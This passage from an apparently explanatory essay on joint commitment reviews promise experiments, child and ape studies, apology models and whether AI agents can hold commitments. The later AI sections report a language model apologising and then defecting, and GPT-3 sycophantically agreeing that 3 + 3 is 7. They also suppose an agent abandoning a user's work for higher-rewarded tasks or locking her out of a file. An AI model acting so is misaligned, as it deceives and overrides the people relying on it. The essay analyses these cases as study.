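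The Jena and Rome experiments also used different games, which could explain their different results without any appeal to the contrast between agreements and one-way promises. In Vanberg's game, the recipient might have been the dictator, so the dictator can ask what she would have done in his place. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that this question may crowd out thoughts of disappointing her. The question hardly arises in the trust game, since A never has the chance to roll. Every A whom B might face had also given up a guaranteed $5, or its equivalent in Rome, by choosing In, while Vanberg's recipients had risked nothing. People may be more considerate towards strangers who have taken a risk, with or without an agreement.

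### What is an agreement worth?

In both games, people who roll give up 4 of the 14 they could have had. The percentages therefore show how many people would rather lose 4 than let their partner down. Presumably fewer would roll if they had to give up more.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues report a lower estimate of the typical value of an agreement, made by Krupka, Leider and Jiang in 2017. In a game where two people each decide how much to give the other, honouring an informal agreement was estimated to be worth giving up about 10% of total earnings. Krupka, Leider and Jiang attributed the effect of agreements partly to social norms, or shared views about how people should act, and partly to beliefs about what others will do.

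If that figure carried over to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, having agreed would be worth about half a point to a player who could get 5 by defecting, much less than the 2 points that defecting would gain. That alone would sway only players who were already close to cooperating, for instance because they were fairly generous. But the figure is an average, and some people may value their word far more.

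### Changing the expectation and leaving the promise alone

Unlike Vanberg, Ederer and Stremitzer kept each promise between the same two people and changed what the recipient could expect. They had 280 students in Los Angeles play a game in which a dictator first sent the recipient a message. If the recipient stayed in, the dictator could give up to $4 of her $14, and the recipient would get three times what she gave. A random device determined whether she was able to give anything, with a five-in-six chance if the device was reliable and a one-in-six chance if it was unreliable. Both players knew which device they had, and each dictator decided what she would give under each device if she was able to.

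A recipient who trusted the dictator completely would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. Dictators who had promised to give something passed on an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one (*p* < 0.01). Those who had sent small talk or nothing showed no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people care about another person's expectations when their own promise supports those expectations.

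Although the recipient's reasonable hopes fell by as much as 80%, what dictators gave after promising fell by only about 8%. Each dictator answered for both devices, which may have led some to give different answers because the question seemed to call for them. Expectations seem to have mattered, but most of what these dictators gave did not depend on them.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) found no such effect in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*. They repeated Vanberg's game with another 192 students in Rome and, after the messages, told each pair whether the chance of a switch was 25% or 75%. Recipients with a promise were less confident when a switch was likely. Yet dictators who kept the same partner honoured their promises 58% of the time when confidence was low and 51% when it was high. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the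 one the expectation-based explanation predicts.

The same experiment only partly confirmed Vanberg's main finding. When a switch was likely, dictators who had promised rolled 58% of the time for their own partner and 28% for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else (*p* = 0.027). When a switch was unlikely, the figures were 51% and 47%, which did not differ significantly. Even the larger gap appeared only in the last four of the eight rounds. So the evidence that people keep their word regardless of expectations is less robust than Vanberg's experiment alone suggests. It gains some credibility because it comes partly from Dufwenberg, who had helped to propose the rival explanation.

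Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019), in *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, avoided the difficulty of manipulating real expectations by telling people what to imagine. In their story, the reader means to buy a product from a seller for $100 after a trip, but then learns that someone else is offering it for $85. In one version the reader had said "I promise I will buy it from you". In the other, the reader had announced a plan to buy it but added that this was not a promise. The reader also learned how likely the seller thought the purchase was. Each of 705 people who had understood the story read one version and rated how likely they were to buy from the original seller. The averages were:

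| Seller's confidence | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure they won't buy** | 10% | 37% |
| **Thinks the chances are even** | 21% | 50% |
| **Sure they will buy** | 30% | 67% |

Buyers were more willing to buy when the seller was confident that they would, even if they had promised nothing. A promise also made them more willing, even when the seller was sure they would break it. Mischkowski and colleagues found that the two effects interacted, with the seller's confidence making a difference of 30 percentage points after a promise and 20 points without one. On average, people who had made a promise to a seller with no confidence in them were more willing to buy than people who had promised nothing to a seller who was certain of them.

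Mischkowski and colleagues relate this to a dispute among philosophers. They take from Thomas Scanlon the view that a promise binds because the promisor has deliberately led someone to expect something, so a promise that nobody believes creates no duty. Seana Shiffrin, as they read her, holds that a promise gives the other person a right to demand performance, whatever that person expects. This right is close to what Gilbert calls standing. The 37% in the top row suggests that many people's thinking is closer to Shiffrin's view.

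This result also makes it harder to believe that one-way promises work only through expectations, because the seller in the story promises nothing in return. But she has made an offer, so some readers may have seen the promise as closing a deal. Nobody had any money at stake, and it is easy to say that one would pay $15 to keep one's word. The buyers in the other version had also explicitly refused to promise, which may have made them feel unusually free. The gap between the columns probably overstates what a promise adds to an ordinary statement of intent.

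### Who makes promises?

People who promise to cooperate may be people who would have cooperated anyway. In the one-way experiment in Rome, Bs who had promised rolled 59% of the time for a new partner to whom nobody had promised anything, compared with 39% for Bs who had not promised. Neither group had made the new partner a promise, so the gap suggests a difference in character. In Vanberg's experiment the corresponding figures were 52% and 56%, perhaps because almost everyone promised, so promising revealed little about character.

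*Promises as Commitments* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2012) tested whether promises bind people even when the partner never receives them. In its version of the trust game, B wrote a message to A, and a random draw decided whether it was delivered. B knew the outcome before choosing, and so knew that an undelivered promise could not have raised A's expectations. Bs who had written an undelivered promise still rolled 39% of the time, compared with 11% of those whose undelivered message contained no promise. When the messages were delivered, the figures were 59% and 45%. Ismayilov and Potters took this as evidence that people feel bound by having promised, even if nobody has heard the promise.

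They changed their minds after running another treatment in which Bs could send messages but not make promises. If promising made people more cooperative, preventing promises should have reduced cooperation, but on average it did not. The published version of the paper, *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* (2016), therefore concludes that cooperators are more likely to make promises, not that promises make people cooperate.

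Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, also varied whether promises arrived, and found that undelivered promises had no effect. In a second experiment, some promises arrived only after the partner had decided whether to trust. These late promises still affected behaviour, though less than promises that arrived in time. The partner had decided without seeing the late promise, so people can't have kept it just to reciprocate trust based on it.

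These results are evidence against the idea that people simply like their actions to match their words, but much weaker evidence against joint commitment. A promise that never reaches anyone creates no obligation to a partner, and no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. So if commitments bind people to each other, only delivered promises should matter. The expectation-based explanation makes the same prediction, so experiments with lost messages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

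Selection also affects what a partner can learn from a promise. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) let the As ask for a promise before deciding whether to trust. Most of them did, and almost every B who was asked gave one. The As were more likely to trust these promises than ones the Bs had volunteered, but the Bs were no more likely to keep them, which is a small instance of the credibility problem.

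### A decisive experiment

To find out why the results from Jena and Rome differ, researchers would need to test each kind of communication in each game. In Vanberg's game, they could let only one player write before the computer assigns roles. In the trust game, they could let A reply, so that she can offer to choose In if B will roll. If people in both games then favoured the partner they had promised whenever both players had written, the suggestion about agreements would be right. If they did so only in Vanberg's game, the game itself would have to explain the difference.

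The researchers would also need to control who receives a promise in return. They can't hand out promises at random. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, when Charness and Dufwenberg gave players a ready-made promise to send in a 2010 experiment, it affected neither expectations nor behaviour. Instead, the researchers could let both players write freely and have the computer block some of the replies. Suppose Ben has promised Ana to roll and she has promised him the same, but he learns only that the computer has withheld her answer. Her expectations are still just as high, and she has not refused him anything. If players in Ben's position rolled less often than those who had read their partner's reply, it would be because they had no agreement that both partners knew about.

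Even this would leave out the main basis of Gilbert's case for stability, which is that neither party can cancel a joint commitment alone. To test that, the experimenters could let dictators who have exchanged promises announce that they want to back out. In one version the recipient would release them. In the other she would see the announcement but be unable to answer it. If recipients expected equally little in both versions, and dictators still rolled more often when nobody had released them, the partner's expectations could not explain the difference.

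## What happens after a lapse or a change of plan?

Suppose Ben has already put his end of the table down. If he had agreed to help, he is still committed. Ana can call after him, and Ben can explain himself, apologise, come back, or ask her to let him off. Commitment could therefore make cooperation more reliable even among people who lapse fairly often, provided they tend to put things right afterwards.

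Repair matters most when cooperation goes on for a long time. Suppose two partners work together for ten rounds on average, with the same chance of finishing after each round, and each of them slips by accident in one round out of ten. They get through a round without a slip 81% of the time. If the first slip ends their cooperation, it lasts fewer than four rounds on average, compared with ten if they can repair every slip.

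### Breach, ignorance or accident?

Ana has to work out what kind of failure she is dealing with before she can respond sensibly. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children's understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, summarise an experiment on this that they published in 2018. An adult got pairs of three-year-olds to agree to work an apparatus together, and the experimenters arranged for one child in each pair to fail in her role. When she seemed to be failing on purpose, her partner very often protested, for example with "No, you can't do it like that!" When she seemed not to know how the apparatus worked, her partner often taught her. When the apparatus broke, her partner did not protest.

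These responses suit their causes, since teaching doesn't help when a partner is unwilling, and protest does little when the partner doesn't know what to do. But all the pairs had agreed to work together, so this experiment can't show whether the agreement made a difference. Kanngiesser and colleagues made that comparison in another part of their work on promises, where children aged three and five protested when a partner broke a promise, but not when the partner hadn't made one.

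Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009), in *Young Children's Understanding of Joint Commitments*, also compared play with and without an agreement. In their first study, an adult either got a child to agree to play a game together or joined in the child's game uninvited. Then she stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds tried to re-engage her, or waited for her to start again, significantly more often if they had agreed to play together. The 24 two-year-olds reacted in much the same way in both cases. Here too, the three-year-olds lost a playmate in both cases, so that loss can't explain the difference. They may still have been responding to a disappointed expectation rather than a broken commitment.

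### Waiting and filling in

Partners can also keep an activity going by making up for each other's failures. Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello (2013), in *Three-Year-Olds' Understanding of the Consequences of Joint Commitments*, tested this with 36 children and a puppet. Half the children agreed to do a puzzle with the puppet, and each did several rounds with it. The other half worked on their own puzzle beside the puppet, which had an identical one. The puppet then caused a series of difficulties.

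First, the child and puppet set off across the room to fetch some blocks, and the puppet stopped halfway because its cap had fallen off. 67% of the children who had agreed to play together (the joint group) waited or helped, compared with 20% of the others. Next, the puppet knocked over a puzzle board. 44% of the joint group began repairing the damage before the experimenter had turned round, compared with none of the others. Gräfenhain and colleagues warn that the children in the joint group were also repairing their own puzzle.

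Later the puppet refused to tidy up its share of the blocks. In the joint group, 78% of children put away all the blocks, including the puppet's, compared with 50% of the others, but the difference was not significant. In a second study with 36 new children, the figures were 94% and 67%, and the difference was again not significant. The difference became significant only when the researchers pooled both studies, at 86% against 58%.

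The puppet also cheated, and children in the joint group were about as likely as the others to tell on it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many stickers they gave the puppet at the end. Having a joint activity seems to have made children more willing to keep the work going, but there is little sign that it made them more generous or more protective in general.

The effect of the agreement itself is harder to determine, because the joint group had also taken turns with the puppet, shared a board with it and heard it say "We did a good job!" after every round. Any of these experiences might have made a child wait for the cap.

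### Leaving by consent, by notice or by neither

If Ben wants to go to the concert, how he leaves can still be better or worse for Ana. In the second study by Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues, an attractive alternative drew 60 children aged three and four away from an activity with an adult. Children who had agreed to play with her were significantly more likely than the others to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by looking at her or handing her the toy. This gives the partner some warning, but it isn't persistence, since the children still left.

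On Gilbert's account, warning is not enough, because Ben needs Ana to release him. The 2019 experiment by Kachel and colleagues tested whether children distinguish between warning a partner and asking to be released. Each of 144 children, aged three and a half or five and a half, agreed with a puppet to collect beads from an apparatus that took two to operate. An adult had them say "Okay" and give each other a high five. When the child had pushed up a cylinder and was waiting for the puppet to take out the beads, the puppet left. It did so in silence, after explaining that it had forgotten something and had to go, or after giving the same explanation and asking whether that was okay. The child could then collect fewer beads alone. Afterwards the adult asked the child whether she should scold the puppet and whether it deserved a bracelet.

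| | Left in silence | Gave notice | Asked and got consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protested, age 3** | 83% | 38% | 8% |
| **Protested, age 5** | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| **Wanted the puppet scolded, age 3** | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| **Wanted the puppet scolded, age 5** | 75% | 58% | 17% |
| **Thought it deserved a bracelet, age 3** | 67% | 75% | 92% |
| **Thought it deserved a bracelet, age 5** | 46% | 50% | 79% |

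Giving notice more than halved the protests as the puppet left, but it did little to improve how the children judged the puppet afterwards. Children who had only received notice were much more likely to want the puppet scolded than those who had given consent. Consent also had a practical benefit for the children left behind, who knew the joint project was over and started collecting beads alone sooner.

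This supports Gilbert's view more than the earlier survey did, in which adults thought that notice was enough. However, the researchers left out six children who refused to let the puppet go, because the procedure could not continue. The children in the last column had therefore all just agreed that the puppet could leave, so they had little reason to complain when it did. Their low rate of protest shows that children stick to a release they have given, but not that they think a partner must ask for one. The verdicts on the puppet that merely gave notice are better evidence of that.

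None of this affected whom the children wanted to play with next time, or how many beads they gave the puppet. If a reputation for leaving badly makes others less willing to cooperate with a partner, that effect did not appear among these children.

### Does a good reason excuse leaving?

The puppet's excuse was neither good nor bad. Kachel and colleagues expected that children would protest less if the puppet had left to save a drowning puppy. Philosophers would mostly agree that children should protest less in that case. In Andersen and Andersen's storm example, the friends who stay at home count on Brian to excuse them.

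Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues (2023), in *Should I stay or should I go?*, found that three-year-olds may not make such allowances. Sixty children each worked with a puppet partner on a task that needed both of them, pushing tubes through a box to free the stickers inside. The child and the partner never agreed aloud to play together. As they started on the last tube, a second puppet appeared. For half the children, it invited the partner to play with some balls, and for the other half, it needed help putting a plaster on its finger. The partner told the child why it was wanted, asked what it should do, and then asked whether it should stay or go.

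Overall, children told the partner to go, or showed some sign of agreeing to it, 32% of the time, and protested 52% of the time. The partner's reason for leaving made no significant difference (*p* = 0.448). Among children who heard about the injured finger, those who were better at justifying their own choices in a separate task were less willing to let the partner go. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and speculate that such children may be more used to arguing for what they want.

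A sore finger is a minor emergency, and a child may well think it can wait until the last sticker is out. The result might have been different with older children or a more serious injury. Bonalumi and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which three- and five-year-olds judged a broken promise less wrong when the puppet that broke it had a good reason, although the reason did not affect whether they told on the puppet or wanted to play with it again. So young children may recognise an excuse when asked to judge an action and still object when a partner leaves them partway through a task.

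The rules for ending a commitment therefore make cooperation more reliable only if both partners know them. Someone who leaves for what he considers an obvious emergency may return to find that his partner thinks he simply walked out. Asking first avoids the problem with little effort, unless the emergency leaves no time to ask.

### Suspending and resuming

Partners often pause a joint activity without wanting to abandon it. The phone rings while Ana and Ben are on the landing, so they put the table down and pick it up again a minute later. Bangerter, Genty and colleagues (2022), in *Every product needs a process*, review how adults handle such interruptions. The person called away typically asks permission, or explains and apologises, before dealing with the interruption. On returning, she checks that her partner is available and helps to work out where they had got to, for example by asking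 "Where were we?" Chevalley and Bangerter, in *Suspending and Reinstating Joint Activities With Dialogue*, tested a model of this process on natural conversations and in a laboratory experiment. They treat the apology as a way to avoid slighting the partner who has been kept waiting.

Bangerter and colleagues also explain why a change of plan need not end a commitment. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who argued that commitments stack up as an activity goes on. Suppose Aaliyah and Bashir agree to go to a concert, and Aaliyah then suggests that Bashir buy the tickets. If he declines, he is still committed to going, and they only have to find another way to get tickets. When a particular arrangement fails, they can return to the more general commitment.

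Stacking commitments can also keep a partner reliable when he should back out, because each new commitment makes backing out harder. Bangerter and colleagues give the example of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people delivered what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and each shock made it harder to refuse the next.

Great apes also resume what they were doing together after an interruption. For *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* (2021), Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues filmed 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in four zoos and recorded 1,180 bouts of grooming and play. When something external interrupted a bout, such as a noise or another ape, the pair resumed it 71% of the time, usually within two minutes. Where the researchers could tell, 73% of resumed bouts continued with the same thing, such as grooming the same part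 of the body. Neither the strength of the pair's bond nor the difference in their rank affected how likely they were to resume.

In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game* (Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues, 2025), a human played tug-of-war with 23 apes and suddenly let go of the hose. On their first trial, more than 60% of the adult apes signalled to the human, but none of the five infant bonobos did. The researchers interpret the signals as attempts to restart the game. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that bonobos and chimpanzees regularly exchanged looks or other signals before they ended a bout of grooming or play, which seems to mark their exit.

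An ape that returns to its partner may just like being groomed. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* raises this objection to an earlier set of observations of bonobos, and points out that researchers usually diagnose commitment when partners make sacrifices to keep the collaboration going. In the zoos, pairs resumed 73% of the time after another ape interrupted them but only 28% of the time after food appeared, which supports the objection. In a separate experiment that Heesen and colleagues cite, bonobos were more likely to resume grooming a partner than grooming themselves. This counts somewhat against the objection, but it could equally mean that they enjoy grooming more in company. On present evidence, apes repair interruptions well when nothing better is available, as we would expect of merely cooperative partners.

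### What an apology has to cost

An apology is meant to reassure the injured partner that the lapse does not mean more will follow, but someone who intends to lapse again has every reason to apologise too. *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* sets out the usual solution, which comes from the theory of costly signals. An exploiter can say a bare "I'm sorry" as easily as anyone. Compensation can cancel out what the exploiter gained from the lapse, while someone who sincerely wants the relationship to continue can make up the loss from its later benefits.

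*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) works out how large the cost has to be. In its model, 100 players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds on average. Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. Before the first round, a player can pay a small fee to propose an agreement that both will always cooperate. If one defects, she owes the other a fixed compensation and the agreement ends. Players sometimes defect by mistake. Over time, they tend to copy whoever is earning more.

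When players could not apologise, the most successful ones proposed agreements, kept them, and defected in every remaining round once an agreement broke down. This revenge raised cooperation above its level without agreements, but it also punished honest mistakes. The researchers then let a player who had defected apologise by paying her partner an amount *g*, after which the partner forgave her and the agreement continued.

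A faker can exploit this by defecting in every round and apologising every time. Against an honest partner, she gains *b* and gives up *g* to apologise, so she gets *b* − *g* per round. If she cooperated, she would give up *c* instead and get *b* − *c*. Faking therefore leaves her better off whenever *g* is smaller than *c*.

Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so that honest partners earn 1 each per round. If an apology costs 0.5, the faker earns 1.5 per round and her victim loses 0.5. If it costs 2, the faker earns nothing and the victim earns 1, as if the faker had cooperated. The minimum cost that keeps fakers out is slightly higher for those who leave others to pay the fee for proposing. With a fee of 0.25, it is about 1.19.

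When apologies cost less than *c*, fakers took over the population and cooperation fell below the level that revenge had sustained without apology. Apology worked best when it cost more than cooperating but less than the compensation for ending the agreement, which was 4 in these calculations. It could remain the best policy at costs somewhat above 4, but at still higher costs revenge won again. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also let players set their own terms for forgiveness, and those who demanded a larger apology than they offered did badly.

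The model applies less to promises between friends than to contracts, because it assumes that whoever breaks an agreement pays the compensation. Nobody in it feels guilty or cares about having agreed. The agreement settles in advance what counts as a lapse and who owes what to whom, and the payments give people a reason to keep it. People can also back an apology with sacrifices that the model leaves out. Ben might miss the concert, or admit his fault in front of friends who will remember it.

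### Apologies from language models

Large language models apologise fluently, so they are a good test of how much an apology is worth. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents running on the same model the result of a round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The researchers ran more than 8,000 of these games, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3.

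After supposedly defecting against a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised, and then cooperated 96% and 99% of the time. Claude cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not, so its apologies partly predicted whether it would cooperate. Mistral's apologies were misleading in some situations. After rounds in which both sides had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not.

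Even a sincere-looking apology did not always restore cooperation, because that also depended on how the other agent responded. Partners cooperated 66% of the time after GPT-5.5 apologised for defecting alone, but only 46% of the time after Gemini did.

In a second experiment, agents could also compensate their partner by taking over some of the partner's penalty points. This table covers the 30 games per model in which the first agent had supposedly defected alone.

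| | Apologies with compensation | Followed by mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 29 | 29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 8 | 8 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 14 | 3 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 30 | 1 |

Claude did better without paying compensation, since 9 of the 16 apologies it made without payment led to mutual cooperation. Mistral paid every time and then cooperated in 18 of the 30 games, but its partner cooperated in only one.

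These results don't contradict the evolutionary model, because the experiment lacked the mechanism that makes costly apologies work there. In the model, players who keep paying the cost earn less, and others stop copying them. In the experiment, the compensation changed some numbers in the prompt but had no later effect, and each game ended after the next choice. The agents had not really defected either, since the researchers had made up the earlier round. The results are therefore good evidence that an apology, even with a payment, does not by itself reveal what a language model will do next. They are weaker evidence of how such agents would behave if lapses and apologies had lasting consequences for them.

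### A rule for software

Long before language models, computer scientists gave software agents a simpler form of repair. In *Teamwork* (1991), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined what they called a joint persistent goal. Two agents have such a goal to bring about some result, for some reason, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that the result has not yet come about.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it to.
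3. Until they mutually believe that the result is achieved, is impossible or no longer matters because the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing that each holds it as a "weak" goal.

The rule for repair is part of the definition of a weak goal. An agent has a weak goal if it is still trying to bring about the result, or if it has privately concluded that the result is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and now aims to make this known to its partner. An agent that discovers the work is pointless may therefore stop working, but it must still tell its partner.

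Suppose Ana and Ben are carrying the table upstairs because Ana's guest needs a desk. If Ben sees that the staircase is too narrow, or hears that the guest has cancelled, he can put his end down once he has told Ana. The offer of a spare concert ticket doesn't release him, because the table can still be moved and the guest still needs it. In that respect the definition is as strict as Gilbert's. But Ben doesn't need Ana's permission to stop when the guest cancels, and if he leaves without telling her, the definition implies only that they did not have a joint persistent goal after all, not that he has wronged her or that she has any standing to complain.

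Nicholas Jennings applied a version of this idea in *Controlling cooperative problem solving in industrial multi-agent systems using joint intentions* (1995). His agents helped manage an electricity network, where several programs had to combine their information to diagnose a fault. He added a commitment to the shared plan alongside the commitment to the goal. An agent could drop the plan if, for example, one of its steps had become impossible or would no longer lead to the intended result. It then had to inform the others, and the group could look for another plan to reach the same goal. Andersen and Andersen's cooks do much the same when they switch to a vegetable lasagna.

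Jennings compared groups of agents that followed these rules with groups that cooperated without them. The rules helped most when joint work had problems, because agents told about a problem did not waste effort on a plan that could no longer succeed.

Suppose one program finds after 10 seconds that there is no fault, while its partner would need 60 seconds to finish its part of the diagnosis. A message that takes 1 second saves the partner 49 seconds of useless work. When keeping track of the joint goal adds 2 seconds to every job, the rule saves time overall only if more than about one job in 25 goes wrong this way.

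Jennings's programs could not feel guilt or resent a partner, and his results don't depend on whether they were really committed. Reliably reporting when and why an agent is stopping may therefore provide much of the benefit that commitment has for repair. However, the children whom the puppet only notified still thought worse of it than those it had asked. The programs also had no reason to withhold information from a partner, since they all served the same network. An agent that would gain from letting its partner keep working would need another motive to report that it was stopping.

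## Is it enough that crediting an AI agent with commitments predicts what it does?

Suppose Ana shares her next job, preparing a set of accounts due at six, with an AI agent. The agent has written "I'll do the second half". At five, another user gives it a job that scores higher on whatever its training rewards. Ana wants to know whether the agent is committed to finishing the accounts or has only produced a sentence that people often write when dividing up work.

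Interpretationists about commitment think an agent has a commitment if crediting it with one best predicts and explains what it does. Realists think being committed requires something more, such as understanding a promise and treating it as one's own.

### Commitments as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave interpretationism its best-known form. To take the "intentional stance" towards something is to predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. Someone playing against a chess computer does this when she expects it to protect its queen. She could not feasibly predict its moves by working out the state of its circuits. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes Dennett's view that people can decide on practical grounds whether to take this stance, without asking whether the machine really has beliefs.

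Dennett (1991) argued in *Real Patterns* that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. By this standard, beliefs can be real patterns rather than useful fictions. Suppose an agent has made a thousand promises and broken two. Instead of listing a thousand outcomes, we could write "kept its word except in rounds 212 and 640". This description works because the regularity is there, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

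The computer scientist John McCarthy went further. In a 1979 essay on ascribing mental qualities to machines, he was willing to credit a thermostat with beliefs such as "the room is too cold". He thought such descriptions were most straightforward for machines whose workings we know, but most useful for those we understand only in part, as is now the case with language models. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen has applied interpretationism to groups. We predict what a company will do by crediting it with goals and opinions, although it has no brain of its own. Companies also make promises, and their suppliers rely on those promises without looking for a mental state behind them.

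If a thermostat can have beliefs, it may seem that anything can have commitments. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that mental concepts are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. This would exclude thermostats, because one simple mechanism already explains everything they do.

These interpretationist arguments are about beliefs, desires and intentions. Extending them to commitments requires care, because a broken commitment must still count as a commitment. The restriction suggests a criterion that allows for this. A committed partner stays when tempted, asks to be released before stopping, makes up for lapses, and objects when the other person leaves. If attributing a single commitment predicts all of this, it unifies quite different episodes, and the pattern can include a broken promise followed by an apology and a repair.

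### How stable are a language model's goals?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether large language models behave in ways that call for this kind of explanation. They also discuss beliefs, desires and intentions rather than commitments. They explain that, for an interpretationist, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

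Some evidence suggests that crediting AI agents with commitments helps predict what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the one who accepts or refuses. Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write a plan, test their work and try again when something fails, so it is natural to describe them as intending to carry out their plans.

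But users set these agents' goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that start each session with no memory of the last. Training, system instructions and the user's request all influence behaviour at once, with no clear order of priority. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. In reply, they suggest that each session may create a separate agent with its own goals, or that the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They conclude that the question is still open.

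Neither reply would reassure Ana. If each session creates a new agent, the one that resumes work on her accounts tomorrow is not the one that made her the promise. Developers can give the new agent a record of earlier promises, and it might honour them as a company honours contracts signed by former directors, but its reliability then depends on how it treats that record. If the stable goal is to please the user, the agent may drop Ana's accounts as soon as another user asks for something else. An agent can therefore have goals that explain each conversation well and still be a poor partner over several days.

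### Two agents with the same record

Suppose Ana's agent is one of two types, which she thinks are equally likely. A steady agent keeps its word 98% of the time, whether or not it is tempted to break it. A fair-weather agent keeps its word 98% of the time when it isn't tempted, but only 30% of the time when it is.

Ana watches the agent for a hundred rounds in which nothing tempts it. Both types are equally likely to act as it does in these rounds, so she learns nothing about which type it is. Then she sees it keep three promises under temptation. The probability of this is 0.98³, or about 0.94, for a steady agent and 0.3³, or 0.027, for a fair-weather agent. The evidence favours the steady agent by about 35 to 1, which raises Ana's confidence that she has one from 50% to 97%.

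| What Ana sees | Odds that the agent is steady | Probability that it is steady |
|---|---|---|
| **100 rounds without temptation** | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| **One promise kept under temptation** | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| **Three kept under temptation** | 35 to 1 | 97% |
| **Three kept and one broken under temptation** | 1 to 1 | 50% |

In the last row, one breach almost exactly cancels the evidence from three kept promises, because a fair-weather agent is 35 times as likely as a steady one to break a given promise under temptation (0.7 against 0.02).

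Average accuracy would hide most of the difference between the two agents. If temptation arises in one round out of fifty, the fair-weather agent keeps its word 96.6% of the time overall, and the steady agent 98%. Someone who always predicted "it will keep its word" would be nearly as accurate about the fair-weather agent as about the steady one. A careless interpretationist might therefore credit both with commitments.

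Interpretationists can, however, require the attribution to predict what the agent does even when it would gain by defecting. "It keeps its word when that suits it" then describes the fair-weather agent better than "it keeps its word". On this stricter version, the fair-weather agent is merely cooperative, and we can find this out without examining its internal workings. This answers much of the realists' worry that an agent which only appears committed will defect when it would gain by doing so.

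Even the steady agent's record doesn't yet show that its promises make a difference, because it might finish any task it starts, promised or not. Ana could check by giving it the same tasks and temptations without asking for a promise. If it still finished 98% of the time, the promise would add nothing, and the agent's reliability might come from habit. If it finished only 30% of the time, the promise would account for the other 68 percentage points. Crediting the agent with a commitment would then predict something that crediting it with habit or helpfulness would not.

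### Finding where a commitment gives way

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, develops a test of this kind into a full account of commitment. On this account, a system is committed to a goal to the extent that it keeps pursuing that goal as well as it can when its constraints change. A constraint is any fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as hunger in a person or a misleading message in a language model's prompt. Experimenters choose a goal, make it harder or easier to achieve, and see whether the system adjusts its strategy. They don't have to identify the system's beliefs or desires first.

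The conditions under which a system fails to keep a commitment show how strong the commitment is. One vegan eats meat when she is very hungry and a restaurant has nothing else, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein regards all three as committed, to different degrees. Some commitments can't be ranked, because a stronger commitment must hold in every situation where the weaker one holds, and in at least one more. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to social awkwardness, neither is more committed than the other.

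This also distinguishes temptation from irrelevant change. If a couple have promised not to watch a series without each other, leaving one of them alone with the next episode tests the promise, but replacing the sofa doesn't. Similarly, staying vegan in both Portland and Berlin shows little if it's equally easy in both cities. Ana's hundred rounds are uninformative because she wasn't tempted in any of them.

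The method can distinguish between two people who behave alike. Suppose two starving vegans both eat meat. One thinks this is wrong but lacks the self-control to refuse, while the other thinks the rule has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein expects training in self-control to change only what the first person does. Ana's agent might likewise be trying to keep its promise and failing, or it might treat every promise as having an exception for when something better turns up. Extra time or a reminder would help only in the first case.

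Fleig-Goldstein thinks some language models already have limited commitments. When a user falsely insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree and apologise, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. But this is a commitment to getting arithmetic right, which GPT-4 doesn't owe to anyone. Fleig-Goldstein also accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to making toast if it kept working when unplugged, fetched bread from the bread box and ordered more when the box was empty. An agent could be committed in this sense to finishing the accounts and still lock Ana out of the file because she was slowing it down. She needs an agent committed to keeping its word to her.

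Fleig-Goldstein also claims that observing such persistence proves that a limited commitment exists, so only predictions about the system's behaviour in untested conditions are uncertain. That seems too strong for agents that behave partly at random. When tempted to break its promises, a fair-weather agent will still keep three in a row 2.7% of the time, so a short run of successes may be luck.

### What realists think is missing

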